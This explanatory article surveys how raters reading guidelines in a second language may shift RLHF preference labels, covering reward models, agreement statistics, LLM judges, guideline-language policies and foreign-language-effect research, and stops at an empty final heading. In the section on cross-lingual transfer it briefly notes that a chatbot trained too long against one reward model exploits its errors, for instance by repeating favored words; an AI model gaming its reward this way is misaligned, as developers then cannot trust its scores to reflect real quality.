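# Preference data from raters who work under guidelines in a second language

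## How a preference label is made and where the languages can differ

A preference label records which of two language model responses a person judged better. Developers collect thousands of these labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model that already writes fluent text to write text people prefer. RLHF suits qualities such as tact or good pacing in a story, which people recognize easily but struggle to define, and which no program can check. The people who label the responses, called raters, follow written guidelines on what makes one response better than another. Raters often read these guidelines in English even when they grew up with another language, and some then apply them to responses that are not in English.

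A preference label is a judgment rather than a measurement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that raters judge under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure, and that two reasonable raters may disagree. If the language of the instructions also affects the label, how much that matters depends on what happens to the label afterward.

### From prompt to trained model

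Suppose a user writes to a chatbot in Korean and asks how to turn down a dinner invitation from a manager. The developer has two responses. Response A is short and rather blunt. Response B is warmer but repeats itself. A rater in Seoul reads the request and both responses, consults the guidelines and picks a response.

Raters may follow detailed instructions when making that choice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes an open dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons between responses written by 17 models. Raters first scored each response from 1 to 5 on five axes, including correctness, clarity and overall helpfulness. Each score had a description. A scale with such descriptions is called a rubric, as is a list of scoring criteria. Raters then said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better,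 giving the most weight to overall helpfulness, then correctness. They justified the choice in 10 to 50 English words.

Under guidelines like these, the rater in Seoul has to apply English categories to Korean sentences, deciding whether the bluntness of Response A leaves it "mostly" or only "partially" helpful, and whether anything in Response B counts as "awkward phrasing".

Three to five people judged each pair. Wang and colleagues discarded any pair that even one rater had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining pair, they kept the three scores closest together, dropped the pair if those three still differed widely, and otherwise rounded their average to get a single score. Developers commonly then keep only the direction of the preference and discard its strength, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

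The labels then train a reward model, which is usually a language model with its output layer changed to produce a single number for a prompt and response. Training raises the number for the response that raters chose and lowers it for the one they rejected. The reward model can then score responses that no rater has read. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) describes two common uses for these scores. In best-of-n, the chatbot drafts several answers and the system returns the one with the highest score, leaving the chatbot itself unchanged. In reinforcement learning, training alters the chatbot so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for changing too much from its original version. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on the labels without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same assumption about how preferences arise.

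In this process, the guidelines affect the chatbot only through the raters' choices, so if raters misunderstood a word in the guidelines, training treats the resulting choices like any other preference.

### Three languages in one judgment

Every label involves three languages. The rater's first language is the one they grew up with, and any language they learned later is a second language, however well they know it. The guideline language is the one in which the rater receives the guidelines and rubric. The response language is the language of the text being judged. The guideline language and the response language can each be the rater's first language or a second language, which gives four combinations.

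| Guideline language | Response language | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's first | Rater's first | A Korean rater judges Korean responses under guidelines translated into Korean |
| Second | Rater's first | A Korean rater judges Korean responses under English guidelines |
| Rater's first | Second | A Korean rater judges English responses under guidelines translated into Korean |
| Second | Second | A Korean rater judges English responses under English guidelines |

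Wang and colleagues appear to have had raters judge Korean responses under English guidelines, since about a tenth of their multilingual comparisons are in Korean and their published guidelines are in English. If the vendor gave raters a translation, the case would belong one row higher. The dataset could also include the reverse of the third row. Raters only had to be fluent to do multilingual work, so a native English speaker who had learned Korean could have judged Korean responses under guidelines in their first language.

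For the other rows, the clearest cases come from projects in which annotators labeled ordinary text rather than model responses. In *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020), native speakers translated the instructions from English, and a second native speaker checked each translation. Annotators could read everything in their first language, but they received the criteria in a translator's words. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026), by contrast, recruited annotators living in Japan and China and presented both the items and the labels to them in English.

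Raters who work in a second language vary widely in how well they know it. Most of the 21 annotators in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) were not native speakers of English; seven were Italian and five German. On average, they had started learning English before the age of eight and rated their own reading at 5.7 out of 6. Findings about annotators like these may not apply well to a rater who learned English as an adult and needs a dictionary to read it.

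The clearest way to isolate the effect of the guideline language is to change only that language and keep the raters and responses the same, as in the first two rows of the table. If Korean and American raters judge the same English responses, the groups differ in country and culture as well as language, and any of these could explain a difference in their labels. Real datasets often mix several of these combinations, which makes the effect even harder to isolate.

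### Random error and shared shift

Whether a language effect would matter depends on the kind of error it produces, and the standard model of preference labels makes the difference precise. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has an underlying reward, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two rewards, d = r(A) − r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

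This is the logistic function. A gap of zero gives a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap grows. Inverting the function gives the gap from the probability: d = ln(P / (1 − P)). In the ideal case, a reward model trained on enough labels for a pair will learn exactly that gap.

The calculation needs a "true" preference, and what counts as true depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. In the first, extension, raters extend the designers' judgments about what outputs should be. The true preference is then the one raters would record if they read the guidelines as intended, and a misreading is an error. If raters are instead there to report what people like themselves want, a Korean rater's own sense of a polite refusal is what the developer hopes to capture. The arithmetic is the same for both roles,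 but they differ in what counts as error.

Take a pair for which the true preference for A is 0.80. The reward gap is ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39. Now let each label have a 10% chance of coming out the wrong way round, through a slip of the hand or a lapse of attention. This is the random-flip model that Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyze, and 10% lies inside the range of 5% to 20% that, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), covers most real annotation noise. The share of labels favoring A becomes

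0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74

and the estimated gap falls to ln(0.74 / 0.26) = 1.05. The reward model understates the advantage of A by about a quarter.

It still puts A ahead. Random flips pull every preference toward one half, but they cannot move it past one half as long as fewer than half the labels flip. A developer who knows the flip rate can also recover the original 0.80 by computing (0.74 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20). Chowdhury and colleagues build a training objective on this kind of correction and show, under simplifying assumptions, that their bound on the remaining error grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. At a 10% flip rate the factor is 1.25, which about 56% more labels would offset.

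A shift that many raters share stays the same size however many labels are collected. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) give a simple formula for it in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters working under a condition that changes their probability of choosing A by δ, the overall preference for A changes by f × δ. The formula applies to any such condition. The paper is about psychological strain, whose effect on preference labels it proposes as a hypothesis and does not measure.

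Suppose the true preference for the blunt Response A in the dinner invitation example is 0.40. The guidelines favor "direct" answers, meaning ones that get to the point, but half the raters take the word to mean frank or unsoftened and choose Response A 70% of the time. The other half still choose it 40% of the time, so the recorded preference is 0.55. The reward gap goes from −0.41 to +0.20, and the reward model now scores bluntness above warmth. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels would have moved the preference only from 0.40 to 0.42. Collecting more labels would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong preference. Correcting for a single flip rate would not fix the error either, because the misreading affects only pairs in which directness is at stake.

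A small shift in preference can grow in the last stage of training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of a preference that moves from 0.50 to 0.53, which adds 0.12 to the reward gap. In an idealized version of reinforcement learning, this multiplies the odds of the favored response by exp(0.12 / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With λ at 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, the odds more than triple. Real training will not follow the formula exactly, but it tends to reinforce a slight preference that recurs across a whole class of prompts.

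Developers often ask several raters to label the same pair and go with the majority. Against independent mistakes this works well. If each of three raters has a 10% chance of choosing the wrong response, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same pair:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three raters each mislabel 10% of pairs and their errors are independent, a majority vote mislabels 2.8%. Now suppose all three mislabel the same 10% of pairs, because the correct label for those pairs depends on a word in the guidelines that they all misread. The vote is then unanimous on every pair but still wrong on 10% of them, the same error rate as a single rater.

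### Agreement and LLM judges

Project managers commonly check their raters by measuring inter-rater agreement, which is how often different raters give the same item the same label. Raw agreement overstates how reliable raters are, because two people choosing at random between two responses will match half the time. Coefficients such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which Artstein and Poesio survey in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, correct for chance. Kappa is the agreement observed beyond chance divided by the maximum possible beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Weighted versions count a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" more heavily than one between neighboring points on the scale.

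Agreement between raters is weak evidence about whether they share a shift, and it can be higher when the labels are worse. In the example with independent mistakes, any two raters agree on 82% of pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.64 if each response is the better one half the time. In the example with the misread word, kappa is a perfect 1, but the majority labels contain more than three times as many errors. Filtering for agreement can make the labels even worse. If four out of five raters share a misreading, a rule that keeps the three closest scores will tend to discard the score from the one rater who understood the guidelines. A developer needs labels from outside the group to detect the shift, for instance from similar raters who read the guidelines in another language.

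Some preference labels now come from LLM judges instead of human raters. An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts or trains to rate responses, usually with written instructions much like those for raters. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at a dollar or more and that of a model's label at less than a cent. Developers now also have language models write a separate rubric for each prompt, which a judge then applies during training. A judge has a guideline language and a response language, but no first language in the ordinary sense. When one model labels a whole dataset, its misreadings recur throughout the data. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while model data has little noise and more bias. Human data has little bias only if raters make their mistakes independently, and they might make the same mistakes when many of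 them read the guidelines in a second language.

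## Three views on which language raters should work in

A developer that wants its chatbot to decline invitations politely in Korean has three broad options. It can keep its guidelines in English and hire Korean raters who read English well. It can have Korean raters work from guidelines adapted to their language and country. Or it can collect most of its preference labels in one language, usually English, and rely on the reward model to apply the same preferences to Korean responses. Each option has published defenders, although some write about content moderation or benchmarks rather than preference labels.

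### One set of guidelines in English

Guidelines for a large labeling project usually keep changing, because raters run into cases the text does not cover and managers add definitions and examples. A developer that keeps versions in 12 other languages and revises the English text 20 times a year must produce and check 240 translations a year. Until each one is ready, some raters work from old rules. Even a careful translation may set a slightly different standard. If the translator renders "direct" with a Korean word closer to "frank", Korean raters will reward bluntness, and a manager who reads only English will not notice.

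Meta has made this argument about the people who review posts on Facebook and Instagram. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures*, the company explains that it keeps its internal guidance in English, even though its public rules are available in 68 translations, because all its reviewers are fluent in English, the guidance changes constantly, and translations "could lead to irregular lags and unreliable interpretations". Reviewing a post is a different task from comparing two responses, but in both cases a company has to get many people to follow the same changing guidelines.

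In preference labeling, Wang and colleagues appear to follow this approach without arguing for it. They require raters to justify each choice in English, which is practical because one manager can then read the reasons behind labels in all 13 languages of the multilingual data. *Framing War Across Languages* required its Japanese and Chinese annotators to be proficient in English, but it also gives no general argument for this approach.

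An audit requires someone to read the responses as well as the reasons. For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark that tests LLM judges in seven languages, the annotation lead reviewed the English, French and Spanish submissions. In the other languages, the annotators reviewed one another's submissions, which catches individual mistakes but may miss a misreading they share.

Experiments with LLM judges give some support for English rubrics. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) trained models to score responses in Spanish and Basque. When the test rubrics were in English, judges trained with English rubrics reached a correlation of 0.73 with the reference scores, against 0.56 for judges trained with translated ones. This may be weak evidence about people, because language models usually learn from far more English than Basque, while the opposite may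 be true of a Basque rater.

A single English text also leaves a lot of translation to the raters. Each rater still has to decide alone which Korean sentences count as "direct". An error in a written translation affects everyone who uses it, but a bilingual reviewer can find and fix it once. When raters misread the English, the reviewer has no Korean text to check.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, objected to English guidance after moderators removed an Instagram post about Arabic slurs for effeminate men. The user had explained that the post aimed to reclaim the words, which Meta's rules allow, but three moderators still found a violation. The Board called it "innately challenging" to apply English guidance to content in other languages and recommended translating the guidance into the Arabic dialects that moderators use. Meta declined. The case is weak evidence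 that English guidance caused the mistake, since the caption was in both Arabic and English and the Board also suspected that moderators lacked capacity or training.

### Native speakers with local guidelines

Most people who use a chatbot in Korean grew up speaking the language. They can tell when a message turning down a manager's request is too curt, though they often can't name the rule it breaks. A developer who wants to please them has good reason to use native speakers as raters. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) had native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese check an LLM judge because subtle linguistic cues may affect how good a response seems.

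In that check, the Korean and Chinese speakers agreed with the LLM judge about as closely as the English speaker did, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 against 0.66. This suggests that the judge missed no more in Korean or Chinese than in English. But each language had only one annotator and roughly 100 comparisons, so a problem confined to politeness could easily go undetected.

*Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024), written for the AI developer Cohere, makes the broader case that it is "key" to use annotators whose experiences cover different languages and cultures. For one of Cohere's datasets, native speakers of eight languages wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful responses and marked each harm as global or local. A global harm is recognizable across the world, while a local one depends on a particular culture or history. People writing guidelines at head office can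 describe the global harms but may not know that some of the local ones exist. The paper also reports that training on local harms made models better at avoiding global ones, so local data may be useful beyond the country it came from.

They do not discuss which language the guidelines should be in. A Korean rater could bring all of this local knowledge to a task with English instructions, so the case for local guidelines needs the further argument that the criteria themselves may not fit. For medicine, *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a rubric in flawless Japanese can still withhold credit from advice that is right in Japan if its criteria assume another country's drugs, guidelines or emergency numbers. *Expanding AILuminate*, from the benchmark organization MLCommons, applies the same reasoning to safety. It describes hazard categories that are "being adapted,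 not merely translated, for each region", because what counts as harmful varies between cultures.

These advocates defend different parts of the view. Peppin and colleagues focus on who the raters are, while the Oversight Board focuses on the language of the instructions. MLCommons and Hisada and colleagues focus on the content of the criteria. A developer could accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

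Projects that follow the view also apply it to different degrees. *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* translated its instructions but did not set out to write new criteria for each country. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026), which gives guidelines for writing test questions about a culture, pairs each instruction with a good and a bad example in the annotators' own language. It also expects annotators to have grown up in the culture and to still live there. *CARE* (2025), a dataset of preferences about cultural questions, recruited native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, but most were international college students and the rest had lived abroad. They may judge politeness differently from people who have never lived abroad.

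Local guidelines also make languages harder to compare. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a benchmark in 12 languages, with questions and scoring criteria written separately for each by experts across India. OpenAI warns against using the scores to rank languages, because the questions differ. Preference data would have the same problem. If Korean raters preferred longer answers than Polish raters did, the cause might be a real difference in taste or a choice one local team made when adapting the guidelines. The developer would also have to decide how far each team could depart from the original guidelines, especially on safety.

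### Labels in one language, carried over by the reward model

Preference labels are expensive. Wu and colleagues point out that developers should ideally collect new ones from time to time, because a chatbot trained too long against one reward model starts to exploit that model's errors. Doing this separately in dozens of languages multiplies the cost, and qualified raters may be hard to find for some languages.

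Wu and colleagues propose training the reward model in one language and using it in others. They assume that a good English response is still good when translated into Spanish. If so, the labels are needed only to train the reward model on what people prefer, because the multilingual language model it starts from can already process Spanish. The assumption is plausible for much of what raters look for, since a wrong date or an off-topic answer is a flaw in any language. Wu and colleagues concede in a footnote that people may judge responses differently across languages when culture matters more.

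They also suggest why a reward model trained on labels in another language might sometimes do better than one trained on labels in the chatbot's own language. A reward model trained on Spanish labels may learn to favor Spanish words that happened to appear in good responses, and a Spanish chatbot can raise its score by repeating them. A reward model trained on English labels favors English words instead, which a chatbot writing in Spanish will seldom use.

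Other researchers have taken up the idea. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) describes English preference data as a "lingua franca" for reward models. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) go furthest, concluding that preference training in many languages does not require preference labels in those languages. In their method, a chatbot writes 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained on English preferences scores them. DPO then trains the chatbot to favor the highest-scoring response over one that scores about two standard deviations below the average.

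This can work even if the reward model's scores mean different things in different languages. Say the model scores a response y in a given language as

s(y) = q(y) + b,

where q(y) is the score that native speakers' preferences would support and b is an error that applies equally to every response in that language. When the model compares two Korean responses, the error cancels:

s(A) − s(B) = q(A) − q(B)

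A reward model could therefore give every Korean response too low a score and still rank Korean responses correctly. Zhang and colleagues base their hypothesis on this, since DPO depends on the gap between two responses' scores rather than on the absolute scores.

An error that favors one kind of response does not cancel out. A reward model trained on English labels that favor bluntness could overrate the blunt Korean response and reverse the ranking in the dinner invitation example, as the misreading of "direct" did. Zhang and colleagues measured their gains with benchmarks and LLM judges, which might also favor English manners. The reward model must also handle the target language well enough to rank responses, and *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on widely used languages were often unreliable in Indian languages with little training data.

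Transfer reduces the number of languages that need labels, but the developer still has to choose raters for the source language. If many of them learned English as a second language, any shift they share will affect the reward model in every language where the developer uses it.

### Mixed designs

Many projects combine elements of more than one view, often by having native speakers work under a common standard. In *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), local raters in 47 language varieties applied shared rubrics. For *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), Singapore's AI safety institute wrote an annotation guide, and institutes from different countries each used it to label responses in one to three languages. Their annotators recorded whether a response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and commented on borderline cases. Such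 comments can help the writers of a shared guide learn where it fits a language badly.

Another possibility is to place a bilingual person between the English text and the raters. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), which tests everyday cultural knowledge, used English as the reference language among its coordinators. Each coordinator was an academic proficient in English and a native speaker of the language they managed. The coordinators recruited annotators who had spent at least half their lives in the relevant region. This structure lets a few coordinators deal with the English so that the raters do not have to. However, the coordinators' reading of the English becomes especially important, because everyone working under them may adopt it.

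Meta defends keeping its general rules in English, but it supplements them with lists of slurs for each region. Regional teams study how people use a term, collect at least 50 posts containing it, and recommend whether to list it. They also help audit the lists every year. OpenAI did nearly the reverse for IndQA by having local experts write the questions and criteria, then supply English translations of the questions so that others could audit them.

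In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users' factual errors, the lead annotator labeled English translations of the responses. Native speakers then corrected the labels against the original text. Both German annotators would have rejected some labels that treated words such as *praxisnah* ("practical") as praise. Their corrections show what a reader of the translation can miss, although native speakers who start from someone else's labels may leave doubtful ones unchanged.

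### The questions that divide the views

The disagreement is partly about what the labels are for. If raters are meant to extend the designers' judgments, in Coyne's terms, they need to understand the designers' text, and it makes sense to keep one authoritative version. If they are meant to report what people like themselves want, a developer has less reason to use the same criteria in every country. Experiments can't settle which aim to choose, but four other questions are factual.

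To test whether working in a second language changes raters' verdicts, a developer could give two similar groups of Korean raters the same responses, one group with English guidelines and the other with Korean. If both groups prefer the same responses, English guidelines save the cost of translation without harming the labels. A consistent difference in one direction would favor Korean guidelines, provided the translation is faithful. It would also be a reason not to rely on transfer from English labels produced by second-language raters. If the English group's verdicts are less consistent but not skewed in one direction, the developer can keep the English guidelines and pay for more labels.

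*Does a second language change how raters use criteria and scales?* Raters might choose the same response but avoid the ends of a five-point scale. This would do little harm when a developer keeps only the direction of the preference, so the case for English guidelines would remain largely intact. It would matter more if raters gave extra weight to criteria that are easy to apply in a second language, such as length or formatting, and neglected tone. Local guidelines would then have the advantage, and those raters' labels would be a poor source for transfer.

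If competent translators can preserve a rubric's standard, Meta's worry about unreliable interpretations is much weaker and local guidelines are easier to adopt. If translation changes the meaning, the case for a single English text is stronger. A translation might also preserve the meaning of criteria that do not suit the country, in which case local experts would have to rewrite them.

The most informative test of whether preferences transfer between languages would compare a reward model trained on English labels with one trained on native speakers' labels in the target language, and ask other native speakers which one ranks responses better. If the English-trained model did as well across a wide range of tasks, most languages would not need their own raters. If it did well on factual accuracy but badly on politeness, a developer could use the English labels for accuracy and pay for local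 labels on politeness. If it did badly on both, the developer would have to collect labels in each language and choose between English and local guidelines for the raters.

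## How judging in a second language changes moral and risk decisions

Psychologists have found in experiments since 2012 that people who understand a problem in both of their languages sometimes answer it differently in the one they learned later. This is called the foreign-language effect, and it may also affect raters' verdicts. The problems in these experiments are gambles and life-and-death dilemmas, which are very different from comparing chatbot responses. But most of the experiments randomly assign people who share a first language to work in one language or the other, which separates the effect of the language from differences between the people.

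### The founding experiments

Keysar, Hayakawa and An (2012), in *The Foreign-Language Effect*, began with the framing effect, a well-known inconsistency in how people treat risk. In a hypothetical problem, a disease will kill 600,000 people without treatment. Medicine A will save 200,000 of them for certain, while Medicine B has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Most people choose A. When Medicine A is described instead as resulting in 400,000 deaths, many switch to B, although the outcomes are the same.

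The researchers gave the problem to 121 native English speakers who had learned Japanese, mostly in classrooms. Among those who read it in English, 77% chose the sure option when the wording was about lives saved, and 47% did when it was about deaths. Among those who read it in Japanese, the wording made no detectable difference. A version about saving jobs produced the same pattern among 144 Korean students, who read it in Korean or English, and 103 English speakers in Paris, who read it in English or French.

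People who barely understood the text might have answered at random, which would also remove the framing effect. To test this, Keysar and colleagues gave the jobs problem in Spanish to 84 English-speaking students. About three-quarters chose the sure option under either wording, but only 14% did when the researchers made the gamble a much better bet, so the students had evidently read the text.

People were also more willing to take favorable bets in a second language. These bets offered equal chances of winning a larger amount or losing a smaller one. Korean students accepted 67% of them in English and 57% in Korean, but the difference appeared only when the stakes were large. Those bets were hypothetical, but 54 English speakers in Chicago who bet with real dollar bills took 71% of the bets in Spanish and 54% in English.

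If raters behaved like these students, working in a second language might improve their labels, because their choices would depend less on wording that doesn't change a response's content. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) reports a change that is harder to call an improvement. The study used the footbridge dilemma, in which a train will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Pushing him is the utilitarian choice, the one with the best overall outcome, but it breaks a moral rule against killing.

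In the first experiment, 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel read the dilemma in either their first language or a second one. Of those who read it in their first language, 20% were willing to push the man, compared with 33% of those who read it in a second language. In a larger experiment with 725 people, the shares were 18% and 44%. Both native Spanish speakers reading in English and native English speakers reading in Spanish were more willing to push than those reading in their first language, so English or Spanish culture is unlikely to have caused the difference.

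The larger gap may be an overestimate because Costa and colleagues assigned the same language to everyone in a classroom, so differences between classes could explain part of it. In the first experiment, which assigned individuals at random, the gap was half the size.

Random error can't easily explain the result. Random flips could raise the share from 18% to 44% only if about 41% of answers flipped. The same students also judged a second dilemma, in which pulling a switch would save the five by diverting the trolley toward one man on another track. In their first language, 81% said they would pull it, compared with 80% in their second. If 41% of those answers had also flipped at random, the second-language share would have been about 56%.

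So many people were already willing to pull the switch that there was little room for an increase. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* reduces this problem because its 152 Chinese speakers were more evenly split. About 57% endorsed pulling the switch in either language, while 22% endorsed pushing the man in English and 10% in Chinese. The second language seems to shift answers to some dilemmas but not others, which in a preference dataset would be a shared shift rather than random noise.

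### How large and how reliable the effect is

Several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, find that people on average decide differently in a second language. Circi and Russo (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, combined 47 experiments, 38 on moral decisions and nine on risk. In a second language, people were more willing to accept harm for a better outcome and less averse to risk. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, confirmed the moral effect for personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge dilemma, in which the person deciding has to use force on the victim.

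The average effect is much smaller than the early results suggested. Later researchers planned a study using an effect size from Stankovic and colleagues, an odds ratio of 1.64, which means that using a second language multiplies the odds of a utilitarian choice by 1.64. That would raise the share willing to push the man from 20% to 29%. The larger experiment by Costa and colleagues implies an odds ratio of about 3.6.

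In *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) drew on 19 papers with 9,672 participants and found an effect of 0.23 standard deviations overall and 0.32 for personal dilemmas. The effect was 0.11 for impersonal dilemmas, such as the switch dilemma, and 0.12 for judgments of everyday conduct, both too small to distinguish from zero. Even the effect in personal dilemmas may be slight, since *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, cites a meta-analysis that put it below the usual benchmark for a small effect.

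The effect also varies widely between experiments. Pooling 91 experiments on moral dilemmas and risk problems, with almost 14,000 participants, gives an average odds ratio of 1.34, but the expected range for the effect in a new, similar experiment runs from 0.29 to 6.11. If effects are normally distributed on a log scale, about a third of such experiments would have a true effect in the opposite direction. A developer therefore couldn't correct its own raters' labels by subtracting the average effect.

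In *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete (2026) found no effect of using a second language on moral choices. They preregistered their predictions and methods, which makes it harder to report only the analyses that work. In their first study, 150 Americans who had grown up with English and knew Spanish judged 24 dilemmas in one of the two languages. The odds ratio for a utilitarian choice was 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 1.38. A second study, with 121 people and different dilemmas, also found no effect on moral inclinations.

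Hu and colleagues list other studies with null, mixed or reversed results and suspect publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. A standard statistical test did not detect this bias in the pool of 91 experiments, but the test can miss it, and the pool contained only published articles.

### Whether fluent speakers show the effect

The meta-analyses reached different results on proficiency, which matters because developers try to hire raters who know English well. Circi and Russo found that proficiency did not change the size of the effect in moral decisions, but that the similarity between a person's two languages did. Stankovic and colleagues found that people who rated their second-language reading more highly were less likely to make the utilitarian choice. Costa and colleagues had found the same pattern in their larger experiment,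 where using the second language raised utilitarian choices by 32 percentage points among less proficient speakers and 20 points among more proficient ones.

Part of the disagreement may come from how studies measure proficiency. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024), a review of 57 experiments, attributes the null findings on proficiency to low statistical power and inconsistent measures across studies. Stankovic and colleagues looked at reading separately, whereas Circi and Russo averaged several skills. Someone who reads English easily but speaks it haltingly would get a middling average, although reading is the only skill that matters for a written dilemma and most of what matters for a rater.

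The review itself supports Stankovic and colleagues. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues converted each sample's self-rated proficiency to a scale from 0 to 100 and called 70 or above high. Personal dilemmas produced a significant effect in about 85% of experiments with intermediate speakers but only half of those with highly proficient ones. Counting significant results is a crude method because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. In addition, all 57 experiments came from 11 articles.

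Related languages are easier to learn, so fluency and similarity between languages often go together, and it is hard to say which one reduces the effect. In the review's cleanest-looking comparison, Swedish speakers showed the effect on the footbridge dilemma in French, where their proficiency averaged 49 on the scale, but not in English, where a different group averaged 78. But English is also closer to Swedish than French is, and Swedish speakers showed no effect in Norwegian either.

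Proficiency may also help explain the null result from Hu and colleagues. Their first group rated its Spanish at 5.5 out of 7, or about 76 on the review's scale. The result is what one might expect if the effect fades in fluent speakers, and it is weaker evidence about people with moderate skills.

Many of the early experiments tested people whose second language was probably too weak for a developer to hire them. Keysar and colleagues' Korean students rated their English at 4.4 out of 10, and the English speakers in Paris rated their French at 3.8. The annotators in *In the Eye of the Beholder* rated their English reading near the top of the scale. If the effect fades with proficiency, such annotators should show little of it. The risk would be greater where raters for a language are scarce and a developer accepts weaker English to get them.

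### Why a second language might change a judgment

Keysar and colleagues suggest that weaker emotion is the most important cause. They cite earlier research, including Dewaele's 2004 work on swearwords and taboo words, as evidence that people react less strongly to taboo words, reprimands and expressions of love in a foreign language, even when they fully understand them. The evidence includes people's own ratings and their skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal. If this explanation is right, a Korean rater would feel an insult less in English than in Korean and penalize a rude English response too little.

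Raters may also judge harmful responses too leniently for the same reason. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a study in which Chinese speakers judged conditions such as flu and breast cancer less severe when they read about them in English. A rater with the same tendency might underestimate the danger of bad medical advice even if they fully understand it.

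Weaker emotion may not fully explain why people make different moral choices in a second language. In one study that Hu and colleagues discuss, speakers of Italian and Venetian, a regional language learned in infancy, had equally strong emotional responses in both languages but made different moral choices. The context in which people learn a language might therefore influence their choices independently of how strongly its words affect them.

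Social norms are one such route. People learn many rules of conduct in their first language, so they may recall those rules less readily when using a second. The overview reports that people judged acts such as jumping a queue less wrong when they read about them in a second language. They also judged harmful lies more acceptable and white lies less acceptable. Weaker emotion might explain the leniency toward harmful lies, but weaker access to norms could also explain the harsher view of white lies, which norms encourage as a courtesy. In the dinner invitation example, a rater with weaker access to norms would object less to the blunt response and also give the warm one less credit for its tact.

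A more hopeful explanation is that a second language makes people think harder, because the effort of reading it may stop them from going with their first impression. A rater would then be more likely to notice that a charming response contains a wrong date. Costa and colleagues found some support for this in a subgroup that took a short test of logical reasoning. 60% solved at least one of its three problems in their second language, compared with 47% in their first. Hu and colleagues report that other studies found no such advantage.

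In both of Hu and colleagues' studies, people took longer to decide in Spanish. In the first, they were also less confident, and the odds that they would change their initial answer more than doubled, but neither finding was replicated in the second. The extra time is weak evidence of careful thought, because reading in a second language is slower anyway. A rater with a quota may not have that time.

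Dias Costa (2026), in *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational*, argues almost the opposite. A second language leaves people less able to formulate moral reasons, the paper argues, so they fall back on the ones that are easiest to express. Saying that five lives are more than one takes less vocabulary than explaining why it is wrong to use a person as a means of saving others.

The argument relies on studies that separate two inclinations, one to follow moral rules and one to seek the best outcome. A simple choice about the footbridge can't do this, since a person might push the man because they care more about the five or because they care less about the rule. Hu and colleagues' second study used a method called process dissociation, which compares two kinds of dilemma. In one kind, harming someone prevents a much greater harm, so the two inclinations conflict. In the other, the benefit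 is too small to justify the harm, so both inclinations favor refusing. If R is the share of refusals when the inclinations conflict and S is the share when they agree, the scores are

U = S − R

D = R / (1 − U)

where U measures the pull of outcomes and D the pull of rules.

As an invented example, suppose people using their first language refuse the harm in 60% of the conflicting dilemmas and 80% of the others, so U is 0.20 and D is 0.75. In a second language, the refusals fall to 54% and 70%, so U is 0.16 and D is 0.64. Both inclinations have weakened, yet people accept the harm in 46% of the conflicting dilemmas instead of 40%. A researcher who recorded only those choices would conclude that people had become more utilitarian. Dias Costa cites several studies that found both inclinations to be weaker in a second language, but Hu and colleagues found no reliable effect of language on either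 score.

Loss of capacity would harm a rater's judgment most when the fault in a response is hard to put into words. A rater can easily use simple English to point out a factual error, but condescension is harder to explain, and a rater who can't explain it may decide the response is fine. Dias Costa's claim about thinner reasons is still a prediction, though the paper proposes a scheme for scoring them. Preference datasets that collect written justifications could be used to test the claim.

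### From dilemmas to preference labels

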